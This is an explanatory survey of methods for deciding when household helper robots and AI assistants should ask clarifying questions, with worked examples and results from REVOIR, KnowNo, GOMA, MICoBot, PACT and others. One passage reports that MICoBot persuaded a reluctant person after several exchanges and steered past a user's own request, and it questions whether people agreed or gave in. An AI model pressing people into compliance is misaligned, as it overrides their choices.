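Waiting scores higher than asking whatever the helper believes, because the calculation assumes that the helper will know the table after either action, and waiting has the smaller penalty. If no clue comes, the helper repeats the calculation at the next step and waits again. It would ask only if a question had a smaller penalty than one step of waiting. Even then, "Is it raining?" would have the same value as "Which table?" if both took the same time, because the calculation doesn't depend on the answer.

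Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognized this problem and proposed planning over beliefs. The helper would work out how each possible action might change what it believes, and what it would do next in each case. In the table, waiting would then have its real value, which is low if no clue is likely, and asking would still have a value of 16.

### Rules for when to ask

#### Horvitz's two thresholds

LookOut, Horvitz's email assistant, could ask the user before opening the calendar. Horvitz treated asking as another option whose expected value depends on the probability that the user wants the service.

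Suppose the helper's only doubt is whether the partner wants the table laid. Laying it saves 20 steps if they do and wastes 30 if they don't, and asking takes 4 steps either way. If p is the probability that they want it laid, the expected saving is 0 steps for doing nothing, 20p − 4 for asking, and 50p − 30 for acting. The helper should do nothing when p is below 0.20, ask when it is between 0.20 and 0.87, and act when it is higher.

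If the partner is busy and the question takes 8 steps, the range for asking shrinks to between 0.40 and 0.73. At 12 steps, the two thresholds meet at 0.6, the ordinary break-even probability, leaving no range for asking. The upper threshold is below the 0.92 found for the two tables because a "no" here stops the helper from making a mistake but doesn't tell it where else to put the plates.

LookOut only had to compare one probability with two thresholds. If the user didn't respond to a question, the assistant waited for a time that depended on how likely they were to want the service, then withdrew. This method works for deciding whether the user wants a single service, but it doesn't extend easily to the 661 goals in Online Watch-And-Help, where the best action depends on many probabilities at once.

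#### KnowNo and several plausible options

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A language model lists four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a score. The robot keeps every option whose score reaches a cutoff. It acts if only one option is left and asks the person to choose if there are several.

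The cutoff comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. The researchers collected 400 scenarios in which they knew the right option. To succeed in 85% of new cases, they set the cutoff at roughly the score that the right option reached in 85% of those scenarios, with a small correction for the limited sample. The guarantee holds even if the language model's scores are poor, because a poor model leaves more options above the cutoff and the robot asks more often. In a kitchen test, the robot asked in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5, and its plans were right equally often with both models.

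A real robot in an office kitchen completed 76% of its tasks with KnowNo and 51% when it never asked. In a harder test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes over several steps. It completed 74% of trials with KnowNo and 38% without help, but with KnowNo it asked at least once in 92% of them.

The guarantee also requires the person to answer correctly, which *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) identifies as a weakness. A more basic limitation for a household helper is that the designer sets one success rate for all tasks, so the robot accepts the same chance of error when choosing a napkin as when choosing a bowl for the microwave, where metal could start a fire. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, describes a 2024 successor that also accounts for the risk of acting on an uncertain choice.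 In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a language model scores a robot's possible behaviours by how well their results fit the instruction and, when the instruction is ambiguous, writes a question that lists the options.

#### Asking when entropy is high

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, use the entropy of the robot's belief. Their system, BALI, infers what somebody is cooking from their actions and from remarks such as "I want a quick Italian dinner". It asks a question when

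entropy ÷ log(number of goals) > C(t)

The left side is 0 when the robot is certain and 1 when every goal is equally likely. C(t), the cost of interrupting, is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, so that the robot doesn't ask several questions in a row.

In the three-plate example, the left side is 0.88. If the interruption cost starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 over 10 steps, the robot can ask again 3 steps after its last question. With a belief of 0.9, the left side is 0.47, so the robot wouldn't ask.

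The rule compares the cost of asking with the robot's total uncertainty, although a question may remove only some of it. BALI estimates how much each question would reduce entropy, but uses these estimates only to choose between questions after it has decided to ask. It can therefore interrupt even when no available question would help much.

#### Four cases where the rules differ

The differences matter because even a small doubt can be dangerous, while other uncertainty can be harmless. The three-plate example and three other situations illustrate this. In each, asking a question takes 4 steps.

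In one example, the partner is making soup, stew, curry or pasta, each with a probability of 0.25. All four need onions, and fetching them saves 20 steps. The helper is as uncertain as it can be about the dish, but it should fetch the onions without asking.

In another case, blue and white napkins are equally likely to be right. The right ones save 5 steps and the wrong ones add 1, so a guess saves 2 steps on average. Asking would save only 5 − 4 = 1 step, because the question counts as 4.

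In the last example, the helper is 95% sure that the partner has finished with a pan of sauce. Clearing the pan away saves 10 steps if the helper is right, but if the partner still needs the sauce, making it again takes 240 steps. Clearing it away without asking therefore loses 0.05 × 240 − 0.95 × 10 = 2.5 steps on average. Asking takes 4 steps, but the helper then clears the pan only if the partner has finished, which saves 0.95 × 10 − 4 = 5.5 steps on average.

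For this table, we assume that a helper using the entropy rule asks when the entropy is above 0.5, and that the set of options includes every option with a probability of at least 0.25.

| Situation | Best value without asking | Value of asking | Value-of-information rule | Entropy rule | Set of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plates, one of two tables | 8 | 16 | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Onions for an unknown dish | 20 | 16 | Fetch | Ask | Fetch |
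| Blue or white napkins | 2 | 1 | Guess | Ask | Ask |
| Pan of sauce | 0 | 5.5 | Ask | Clear it away | Clear it away |

KnowNo handles the onions correctly because its options are next steps, not goals, and every dish has the same next step. But it does not account for how serious a mistake would be, and throwing away the sauce is much worse than choosing the wrong napkins. A designer could lower the cutoff until the robot asked about the pan, but then it would often ask about napkins too.

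The value-of-information rule requires more input from the designer than the other rules, because someone has to estimate savings, harms and the burden of asking. If those estimates are very poor, a calibrated set of options may be safer because it at least keeps the error rate near a chosen level.

### Questions in a cooking simulation

Ghose and colleagues tested BALI in 967 simulated cooking sessions. In each session, a simulated person stated two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", then took turns with the robot to prepare one of 30 recipes. The researchers counted the steps the pair took beyond those the recipe needed, and how often the robot's best guess was the right recipe. In the table, the versions that asked questions used a small language model.

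| What the robot knew in advance | Extra steps, no questions | Extra steps, with questions | Right recipe, no questions | Right recipe, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list of recipes | 4.90 | 4.10 | 57.5% | 75.2% |
| The 30 recipes | 1.92 | 1.64 | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| The recipes and many ways to make each | 0.12 | 0 | 68.4% | 95.0% |

Without a list of recipes, the robot asked 1.94 questions per session and avoided 0.8 extra steps, or about 0.4 per question. That could still be worthwhile, because answering "red or white sauce?" takes much less time than cooking something unnecessary. A larger model reduced the extra steps to 3.12. But most of the benefit came from combining actions with language. A language model choosing actions from the stated preferences alone caused 11 to 13 extra steps, while BALI caused 4.90 without asking any questions.

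The last row is the best evidence against using uncertainty about the goal to decide when to ask. The robot asked 1.23 questions per session and became much better at naming the recipe. But without questions, it caused only about one extra step in every eight sessions, because it usually took useful actions without knowing the recipe. It therefore asked roughly ten questions for each extra step it avoided.

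The researchers also report that when the robot could ask questions but had no list of recipes, its last wrong guess came only 6% to 7% of the way through a session. This is hard to reconcile with the robot being wrong about a quarter of the time, so the counts of extra steps are a better guide.

The researchers tried the system on a real robot arm in three sessions with people from their own research group. In one session, the robot asked whether the person would use the pan or the bowl, and learned that they were making a salad. The system took 12 to 14 seconds to work out each step, a delay that could burden a real partner more than the question.

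### REVOIR

REVOIR, the method that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues introduced, estimates the value of information directly. The name stands for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. It needs no training, because a language model carries out each step when the helper has to decide:

1. The model proposes several descriptions of what the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The scores become the helper's belief.
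2. It proposes one or more actions and estimates how good each would be under every description. The best average, minus the action's cost, is the value of acting.
3. It proposes several questions. For each one, it imagines how a user with each intent would answer, updates the belief, and estimates the value of the best action afterwards.
4. It averages these results and subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the answer. This gives the value of asking.
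5. The helper asks the best question if asking has the higher value. Otherwise it acts.

With the three plates, the helper would imagine one partner who wants them on the kitchen table and another who wants them on the coffee table, and find that their answers lead to different actions. With the onions, the imagined answers would also differ, but the helper would fetch the onions either way.

#### The ADAPT benchmark

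*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) introduced the household test, a text-based simulation of a home where a helper prepares breakfast. It has 8 tasks, such as making an omelette, and 16 simulated users. Each user has about 14 preferences, of which 5 or 6 apply to a given task. A user might want non-dairy milk, coffee from the espresso machine, or drinks served before food. A language model plays the user and uses the list of preferences to answer the helper's questions.

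The score is the share of relevant preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies. If the helper forgets to make the tea, every preference about tea counts as violated, so the score depends on planning as well as on asking.

Patel and colleagues also trained a helper to ask. Their method, Reflection-DPO, uses a "teacher" model that knows the user's preferences and a "student" that doesn't. When the two choose different actions, the student suggests a question that might have led it to the teacher's choice. The usefulness of the question is

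P(teacher's action | question) − P(teacher's action)

according to the student. If the difference is large enough, the question becomes a training example. If the student already thinks the teacher's action more likely than its own, or the two are close and the question wouldn't help, the teacher's action becomes the example instead. Suppose the teacher adds almonds to the cereal and the student doesn't. A question about toppings would make the almonds easier to predict, so the student learns to ask it.

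This method partly resembles the value of information, since it rewards questions for leading to better actions, but it doesn't penalize asking. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the trained helper asks more than it needs to.

All the helpers in the table used Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024. The number of questions is for "new users", meaning users whose preferences the method had not seen in training or in its prompt.

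| Helper | Preferences satisfied, familiar users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained model | 34.7% | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| ReAct, which reasons in words before acting | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.2 |
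| REVOIR with example users | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows all the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With example users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as Reflection-DPO, which satisfied 43% to 44%. It also did better than the helper that asked before every action. That helper often asked about things it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat.

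The 58.8% for familiar users somewhat overstates how well REVOIR performs, because its prompt included the complete preference list of the user it was helping, along with other users' lists. REVOIR still had to work out which list applied, but that is much easier than discovering the preferences from nothing. The 56.0% for new users is a fairer result, and the 6-to-7-point lead without any examples is the most cautious comparison with the trained helper.

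The better question rule doesn't explain the whole improvement either. In one version of REVOIR, the helper kept six complete lists of possible preferences. In another, it gave each preference its own probability. Without example users, the version with complete lists scored 33% to 36%, about the same as ReAct, while the version with separate probabilities scored 49% to 52%. Both versions asked roughly two questions. Keeping a separate probability for each preference therefore accounts for much of the gain, perhaps because the helper can then judge that a user probably likes oat milk without also having to decide about toast.

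Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the cost of a question at 0.0005, so a question had to raise the expected score by only 0.05 percentage points to be worth asking. With so low a threshold, a helper with good estimates should have kept asking while any useful question remained. REVOIR stopped after about two questions and still scored below the model with full information. Planning errors may explain some of that gap, but REVOIR probably also stopped asking too soon.

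#### Value of information against information gain

A separate test gives a cleaner comparison. It used ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran REVOIR and a variant called REIGN, which used the same belief but valued questions for reducing uncertainty rather than for improving the final answer. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

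With the small Llama-3.1-8B model, both helpers asked about 1.9 questions at the tightest limit on message length, where REVOIR scored 0.537 and REIGN scored 0.526. At the loosest limit, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions and scored 0.553, while REIGN asked 9.1 and scored 0.536. The difference in the number of questions is more convincing than the difference in scores, which is small for a test of 380 cases. A helper that took a majority vote over 20 attempts scored 0.564, but used more than three times as much computation as REVOIR.

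More reasoning didn't reliably lead to better decisions about asking. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned longer using ReAct, it asked fewer questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided the problem in another way. When it answered directly after some reasoning, it often listed the actors from every version of the film, and it outscored the helpers that asked questions. Like handing over the plates, this serves several possible goals with one action. However, the scoring didn't penalize long answers, and few people want a helper to set both tables when they need only one.

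### When corrections can replace questions

The partner can also correct the helper after it acts. This takes effort only when the helper is wrong, whereas a question takes effort every time.

Suppose the helper puts the plates on the wrong table, the partner says "no, the other one", and the helper moves them itself. If the partner still finishes 10 steps sooner than they would have alone, acting first is worth 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17 steps. Asking first is worth 16, so the helper should act and let the partner correct any mistake.

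Let D be the difference between getting it right the first time and having to fix it. Asking is better when

(1 − p) × D > cost of the question

In the original example, D is 50, so the limit is still 0.92. With the quick correction, D is 10 and the limit falls to 0.6. If D were less than 8, a 4-step question about two tables would never be worthwhile, even at a belief of 0.5.

When REVOIR calculates the value of acting, it adds what the helper could gain by acting again after a correction. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of the most likely description, so a helper that is 70% sure of that description expects a correction 30% of the time.

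Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with the ambiguous questions. In one condition, the helper's first answer was final, while in the other a simulated user could correct it. The table gives averages per conversation with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Helper | Questions, first answer final | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Questions and corrections together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, short messages | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
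| REVOIR, longer messages | 5.18 | 2.40 | 1.23 | 3.63 |
| REIGN, longer messages | 8.18 | 7.77 | 1.48 | 9.25 |
| Asks until entropy is low | 3.86 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 11.86 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 5.09 |

When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked about half as many questions. With longer messages, the user also responded fewer times overall, and the score rose slightly, from 0.550 to 0.569. With short messages, the total number of responses rose slightly. None of the other helpers in the table reduced the total. The one that asked until entropy was low used a different threshold in each condition, so corrections alone don't explain its large increase.

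In a small study with nine people, participants accepted 10 of 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, which suggests that the simulated user may have been too strict. But some of the accepted answers didn't fit the intended meaning, so perhaps the participants were lenient. Either way, a helper can't count on a real partner to correct every mistake.

These results are about text, where replacing a wrong answer takes only another message. The ADAPT tests didn't allow corrections. In a kitchen, a correction works only if the partner notices the mistake and the helper can reverse it, which is impossible if, for example, it has poured the sauce down the sink.

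### What REVOIR leaves out

REVOIR looks only one question ahead and assumes that the helper will act as soon as it has the answer, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose the partner wants wine glasses or water glasses on the kitchen table or the coffee table, with all four combinations equally likely. Putting the right glasses on the right table saves 20 steps, and any mistake adds 30. The partner's hands are full, so the helper can't hand anything over.

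Guessing now would lose 17.5 steps on average, so doing nothing is better. If the helper learned only the table, it would still have an even chance of bringing the wrong glasses, and guessing would lose 5 steps on average. The first question therefore appears to be worth nothing, and a helper that looks only one question ahead does nothing. A helper that looks two questions ahead would ask, because asking both, at 4 steps each, would save 20 − 8 = 12 steps.

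In the ADAPT tests, REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before doing anything physical. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that this put it at a disadvantage, since the other helpers could ask while they worked. For example, some users want the espresso machine if there is one and pour-over coffee otherwise. A helper that looked around the kitchen first could avoid asking about equipment that isn't there. Because the simulated users left all the physical work to the helper, the tests also can't show whether REVOIR would wait when it should.

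Language models played all the users who answered questions in these tests. In one further test, the simulated user gave a dismissive reply such as "just go with your best guess" to 20% of questions or corrections. REVOIR still scored highest when the first answer was final. This test covered unhelpful answers, but simulated users never lose patience, and the researchers themselves chose the penalty for asking. If a real partner found each question twice as tiresome as the designer assumed, the helper in the three-plate example should stop asking at a belief of 0.84 instead of 0.92.

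## Choosing what to ask, and asking less over time

So far the helper has had only one question to ask, "Which table?" It could also ask "What are you doing?" or "Shall I bring the plates?" The value of each question depends on which decisions the answer would change and how much effort the partner needs to answer.

Suppose asking "Which table?" still takes the equivalent of 4 steps. Asking "What are you doing?" takes 6, because the partner has to stop and describe what they are doing. Even then, they mention the table only half the time. A question the partner can answer with a nod takes 2.

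The table below compares two moments. In the first, the partner has just come in, and the helper assigns the same probabilities as it did before the walk to the dishwasher: 0.4 to setting a table, 0.4 to putting groceries away and 0.2 to preparing a meal. The right help with any of these chores saves 20 steps, and the wrong help adds 30. Handing plates to someone doing another chore adds 8 steps. In the second moment, the helper knows that the partner is setting a table and is unsure only which one. At both moments, if the partner is setting a table, there is a 0.7 probability that it is the kitchen table.

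| Question | Steps to ask and answer | Steps saved, chore unknown | Steps saved, only the table unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What are you doing?" | 6 | 11.6 | 8 |
| "Which table?" | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| "The kitchen table?" | 2 | 3.6 | 18 |
| "Shall I bring the plates?" | 2 | 3.2 | 6 |
| No question | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The open question is the best one early on because the helper might go to the fridge, the stove or a table depending on the answer. Once the helper knows the chore, asking that question is no more useful than handing the plates over in silence. The best question is then "The kitchen table?", because there are only two tables and a "no" is as informative as a "yes".

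"Shall I bring the plates?" ranks last among the questions at both moments. The partner would say yes whichever table they were setting, so the helper wouldn't learn from the answer where to put the plates. The question is more useful when the helper is unsure whether the partner wants help or has a hand free to take the plates.

The helper can also ask a follow-up question, such as "The kitchen table?" after it asks "What are you doing?" and hears "setting the table". This raises the value of asking at the first moment from 11.6 to 13.6 steps.

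### Narrowing down with yes-or-no questions

With more than two possibilities, the choice of yes-or-no questions affects how many a helper needs to ask. Suppose the partner wants one of four cups, each a different colour, with two on the counter and two on the table. If all four are equally likely, the helper can always find the right one in two questions by asking "Is it on the counter?" and then asking about colour. Going through the colours one at a time takes 2.25 questions on average. But if the partner chooses the red cup 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, starting with "Is it the red one?" lowers the average to 1.5. So a helper that knows its partner's habits should ask different questions from one that has just arrived.

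In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to ask which object a user wants. A user requests "the cup" in a home with several cups, and the robot has to find them and work out which one to bring. It can ask only about an object's type or colour, location and size. The researchers trained the robot's small vision-language model by reinforcement learning. A larger language model was given the right object and listed in advance the questions that would help identify it, and the robot was rewarded for asking them.

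| Helper | Success, familiar kinds of request | Success, new kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a matching object at random | 37.3% | 23.7% |
| Trained without being able to ask | 33.7% | 22.4% |
| Trained to imitate successful runs | 48.2% | 34.1% |
| Trained with rewards for useful questions | 89.8% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o, given worked examples and a full description of the home | 96.2% | 94.7% |

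Without questions, the trained robot did no better than choosing at random. With them, it brought the right object in most cases, but asked about 2.6 times as many questions as it needed. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did even better when it could read where everything was. Its success rate fell to 61.8% and 49.2% when it had to explore, so a good part of the difficulty was finding the cups rather than choosing questions.

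Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained versions with different question limits. Those with higher limits succeeded more often but also asked more, so a designer has to decide how much extra success justifies the interruptions.

Their efficiency score penalizes a helper for asking too few questions as well as too many:

score = success ÷ (1 + |relevant questions − minimum needed| + irrelevant questions)

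This score makes sense when every user is a stranger, because a robot that asks nothing can succeed only by luck. It would be a poor score for a helper with a memory. If a task needs two questions and the helper remembers both answers, it scores only 1/3 for fetching the right cup without asking, but 1 if it asks both questions again.

### GOMA and the effect on plans

A helper can also volunteer information. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, treat telling and asking as the same kind of choice. Their helper keeps an estimate of what its partner knows, based on what the partner has been able to see. At each step it compares every fact it could share, every fact it could request, and silence:

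value of telling = D(partner's plan after hearing the fact, partner's plan now) − C

value of asking = D(helper's plan after the answer, helper's plan now) − C

Silence is worth zero. C is the penalty for speaking, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the partner needs plates and is equally likely to look in the cabinet or the dishwasher, and the helper knows the plates are in the dishwasher. Telling the partner raises the probability of looking there from 0.5 to 1, a divergence of ln(1/0.5), or 0.69. If the partner was already 90% likely to look there, the divergence is only 0.11. With C at 0.2, the helper speaks in the first case and stays quiet in the second. It would never mention the apples, because knowing where they are wouldn't change the partner's plan.

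The divergence doesn't measure how many steps a remark saves, though. Directing the partner to one of two equally close stacks of plates changes the plan as much as saving them a trip upstairs. A value-of-information calculation would have to estimate a remark's effect on the whole task. Ying and colleagues use the divergence instead because that effect is hard to estimate.

GOMA asks about the state of the home or the work, such as where the forks are. It infers the goal from the partner's actions and words, so it couldn't ask a question about the goal, such as "Which table?"

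#### Tests with simulated partners and people

In 25 VirtualHome scenarios, each run three times, a simulated partner with GOMA finished in about 20 steps on average, a speedup of 55.8%. The researchers also tested CoELA, a helper run by a language model, and a helper that shared random facts the partner didn't know. CoELA sent 3.03 messages per episode but talked only about its own tasks. When told to find a fork, it would report finding the fork but never mention the plates it had passed. The random helper sent 5.41 messages, mostly irrelevant, but did slightly better than a silent one because it sometimes shared something useful.

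That small advantage disappeared with human partners. Twelve participants each did five trials, one alone and one with each of four helpers. They stopped paying attention to the random helper after too many irrelevant remarks, and it then did no better than a silent helper. Afterwards they rated how helpful each helper was, whether it understood their goal, whether its messages were useful and whether it communicated more than necessary. GOMA had the best ratings, while participants said that the random helper talked too much. With one trial per person and helper, the study is too small to measure these differences well, but it does show a flaw in the simulated partner, which keeps paying attention no matter how many irrelevant remarks it receives.

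A second test used the cooking game Overcooked, with the partners in separate rooms. The researchers added up steps, messages (each counted as only one step) and a penalty for food that went cold, so a lower total was better. GOMA's total was 58.1 and a silent helper's was 65.1. A helper that reported every finished subgoal and regularly asked about progress did worse than the silent one, with a total of 72.0.

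### When either side can start the conversation

In most of these tests, the helper decides when to talk. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), both the person and the robot can make, accept and refuse proposals. The robot, MICoBot, has to settle who does each step, but it doesn't have to infer the goal because it is given the task. It can't do some of the steps itself, such as cutting open a package.

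For each step, MICoBot compares two costs. If it does the step itself, the cost is the time it expects to take, including time lost to failed attempts. If it asks the person, the cost is

α × the person's time ÷ p

where α is how much more a person's effort counts than the robot's, and p is the chance that the person will agree. Say a step takes the person 20 seconds or the robot 60, and α is 2. If p is 0.8, asking has a cost of 50, so the robot asks. If the person has been answering grudgingly and p falls to 0.5, the cost is 80 and the robot tries the step itself. A language model estimates p from the tone of the conversation so far.

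Eighteen people each did one of three household tasks with MICoBot and with a robot whose language model divided the work directly. MICoBot finished 78% of the tasks and the other robot 28%. The other robot asked for help less often, 0.9 times per trial compared with 2.9 for MICoBot, and kept assigning itself steps it couldn't do. People did 40% of the steps with MICoBot and only 18% with the other robot, yet 78% of them preferred MICoBot.

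The conversation raised people's acceptance of MICoBot's requests from 55% to 86%, but this figure doesn't distinguish people who were glad to help from people who gave in. In one trial, the robot persuaded a reluctant person to open the package after several exchanges. In another, the person wanted to straighten the tissue paper in a gift box and asked the robot to lift out the toy car. The robot replied by asking for help with the lid, and then brought up the ribbons.

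Yu and colleagues also ran simulations in which only one side could start a conversation. The results were especially poor when only the person could, because the robot couldn't ask for help with steps it was unable to do. When only the robot could, they were slightly worse than when both could. That small gap may understate the benefit of letting people speak first, since the partner with the tissue paper had noticed a problem that wasn't in the robot's plan.

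### What memory does to the value of a question

If the helper remembers the answer, a question that isn't worth asking for one evening can be worth asking for several. With the blue and white napkins, guessing saved 2 steps on a single evening and asking saved 1. If the preference stays the same for two evenings, guessing both times saves 4 steps, while asking once and remembering the answer saves 10 − 4 = 6.

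But guessing can teach the helper too. If the partner swaps the wrong napkins for the right ones, the helper saves 2 steps on the first evening and 5 on the second, or 7 in all. Asking is better only if the partner would put up with the wrong napkins and give no sign that they were wrong. Early questions should therefore be about lasting preferences that the helper couldn't learn by watching.

*Communication-Efficient Desire Alignment for Proactive Embodied Human–Agent Interaction* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025 as *From Strangers to Assistants*) studies how a helper can get to know a new user with little talk. In its simulated home, HA-Desire, a language model plays a user who has lasting values but says only vaguely what they want. The helper, FAMER, infers the user's wishes from hints. For example, it might take "nothing heavy tonight" as evidence that the user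 would prefer fruit to pudding. Before asking anything, it checks whether it already has the answer. If it doesn't, it asks a specific yes-or-no question, such as whether the user would like an apple. It keeps information relevant to the user's goals and reuses it over three episodes.

FAMER completed more of its tasks and communicated more efficiently than earlier methods, and the advantage held with different language models. This supports combining inference, memory and selective questions, although no real users took part. Three episodes are enough to show that remembering helps, but too few to show what happens when the user's tastes change.

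### PACT and questions over several days

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, follow helpers for longer. Each simulated day has 12 one-hour steps from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. At every step the helper works as follows:

1. It proposes several things the person might be trying to do and filters out the unlikely ones.
2. It decides whether to ask about this intent.
3. It works out which objects or actions would help with that intent.
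4. It decides whether to ask about this task.
5. It acts, then stores what it saw, asked, heard and did.

"What are you doing?" is a question about intent, and "Which table?" is a question about the task. Each question uses part of a daily budget, and when the budget runs out, the helper has to guess. Asking about napkins at noon could leave none of the budget for asking about the pan of sauce in the evening.

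The experiments used 5 homes and 10 simulated people, each with their own personality and routines. In the easier version, each intent consisted of three tasks of moving objects, and the helper saw the first one with a written description. In the harder version, each intent consisted of five freer tasks, and the helper saw the first one without a description. The researchers ran both versions with one person for five days, either in the same home or in a different one each day. They also ran nine-day sequences in which three people took turns, in either one home or three.

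#### Eight ways to decide

He and colleagues kept the rest of the helper the same and changed only how it decided whether to ask.

| Policy | How it decides | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ASK-RL | Reinforcement learning with a penalty for asking | High accuracy with fewer questions, most of them early |
| ASK-L2D | Learns to weigh a likely mistake against the cost of asking | Much the same as ASK-RL |
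| ASK-SFT | Learns from labelled past decisions | Varied a lot between settings |
| ASK-FewShot | One prompt with two examples | Asked most, did well on tasks but less well on intent |
| ASK-ZeroShot | One prompt without examples | Asked often without a matching gain |
| ASK-ToT | Compares several lines of reasoning | Unsteady, often asking little at first and more later |
| ASK-ProactiveCoT | Works through a series of smaller questions to itself | Asked little and gained little |
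| ASK-UoT | Makes the checks most likely to settle its doubt | Asked little, efficient on some later days but less accurate overall |

Helpers that could ask generally did better than those that always guessed, and the advantage was clearer in the harder version. ASK-RL and ASK-L2D asked many questions at the start and fewer once they had a history to draw on. That history was less reliable when the person or home changed.

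The simulation makes asking look better than it would be in a home. A question about intent always gets the true intent, and a question about the task gets the objects or actions needed. After every step, an automatic check compares the helper's choices with what the person wanted, and the learned policies train on the results each night. In a home, the person would have to supply that feedback, perhaps by correcting the helper, but the simulation doesn't count it as questions.

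The reward for ASK-RL also sets an odd limit. Rightly going ahead earns 1 and wrongly going ahead earns −1. A necessary question earns 1 − c and an unnecessary one −c, where c is the cost of asking. If q is the chance that going ahead would be right, asking earns more on that one decision when

q < (2 − c) ÷ 3

Even if there is no separate penalty for asking, the helper should go ahead once it is more than two thirds sure. In the plates example, asking was worthwhile until the helper was 92% sure. The threshold is lower here because the helper loses the whole reward for a correct action if it asks unnecessarily, even though it could still act correctly after hearing the answer.

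#### Accuracy divided by questions

To compare policies, He and colleagues define clarification utility:

U = accuracy ÷ (1 + questions per step)

A helper that is right 90% of the time and asks one question every two steps scores 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6. One that is right 60% of the time and never asks also scores 0.6. Over ten steps, the first helper gets three more steps right, but the five questions it asks cancel out that gain in the score.

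Over ten evenings in the plate example, the helper that asks saves 180 − 30 − 20 = 130 steps, while the silent one saves 120 − 120 = 0.

U penalizes questions very heavily, and the penalty grows as the helper improves. One more question increases U only if it raises the chance of success by more than the current value of U. When U is 0.6, even a question with a perfectly reliable answer lowers U unless the helper is less than 40% sure of succeeding without asking. When U is 0.9, the threshold falls to 10%. Designers can therefore use U to rank two policies that are similarly accurate, but a helper trained to maximize it would guess far too often.

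Ratios of this kind can also favour helpers that fail without taking much human effort. In the MICoBot trials, the robot that finished 28% of the tasks had a higher success rate per second of human effort, 1.19 against 0.83, mainly because it succeeded at the easiest task.

He and colleagues acknowledge that counting every question equally also hides how much work each one takes to answer. Two helpers that get 10 of 12 steps right and ask 6 questions both score 10/18, or 0.56. But if one asks questions that need only a nod and the other asks "What are you doing?" each time, answering takes the first helper's partner the equivalent of 12 steps and the second's 36. A question also counts the same when the partner is carrying a hot pan.

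It is also somewhat unclear how to count questions, because the definition uses the number of questions per step, but elsewhere the researchers describe the rate as the percentage of steps with a question. A helper that asks about both intent and task at every step, with an accuracy of 0.9, would score 0.3 by the first count and 0.45 by the second. Reporting accuracy, the number of each kind of question and the partner's time separately would be safer.

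### Signs of asking too much or too little

The number of questions alone can't show whether a helper asks well. When Ramrakhya and colleagues tested robots on new kinds of request, the one trained by imitation asked 0.8 times the minimum number of questions, and the one trained with rewards asked 2.5 times the minimum. The robot trained with rewards asked too many questions, but it succeeded nearly twice as often as the other, which asked too few.

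A designer can learn more from what happens around each question:

| What the log contains | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The helper would have done the same after any plausible answer | Too much asking |
| The helper asks for something the partner told it last week, and nothing has changed | Too much asking |
| The partner's replies get shorter or stop | Too much asking, or questions at bad moments |
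| The partner keeps correcting mistakes that a nod could have prevented | Too little asking |
| The helper repeatedly tries something it can't do | Too little asking |
| Questions become rarer while corrections become more frequent | Too much trust in old answers |

The first sign is the easiest to test, because the designer can replay the moment with each possible answer and see whether the helper's next action changes. Asking fewer questions is an improvement only if corrections don't increase at the same time.

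### When remembered preferences mislead

Suppose the helper has learned that its partner eats at the kitchen table, and each day there is a 2% chance that the partner has switched to the coffee table for good. If the helper sees where the plates end up each evening, it starts the next day with a belief of 0.98 in the kitchen table and has no reason to ask. If it gets no evidence, its belief falls to 0.92 after four days and 0.90 after five, when "Which table?" becomes worth asking again. The helper should therefore give old answers less weight as time passes, and discount them faster for habits that change often.

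A helper also has to delete information from its memory when it is no longer true. In *CarryOn* (2026), a sandwich-making robot recorded its user's preferences and where the ingredients were. After users revised their preferences, it followed the new ones in 20 of 24 subtasks. The researchers also swapped ingredients after the robot had memorized their places. They counted its memory as corrected only if it recorded the new place and deleted the old one, because a robot that kept both could still go to the wrong shelf.

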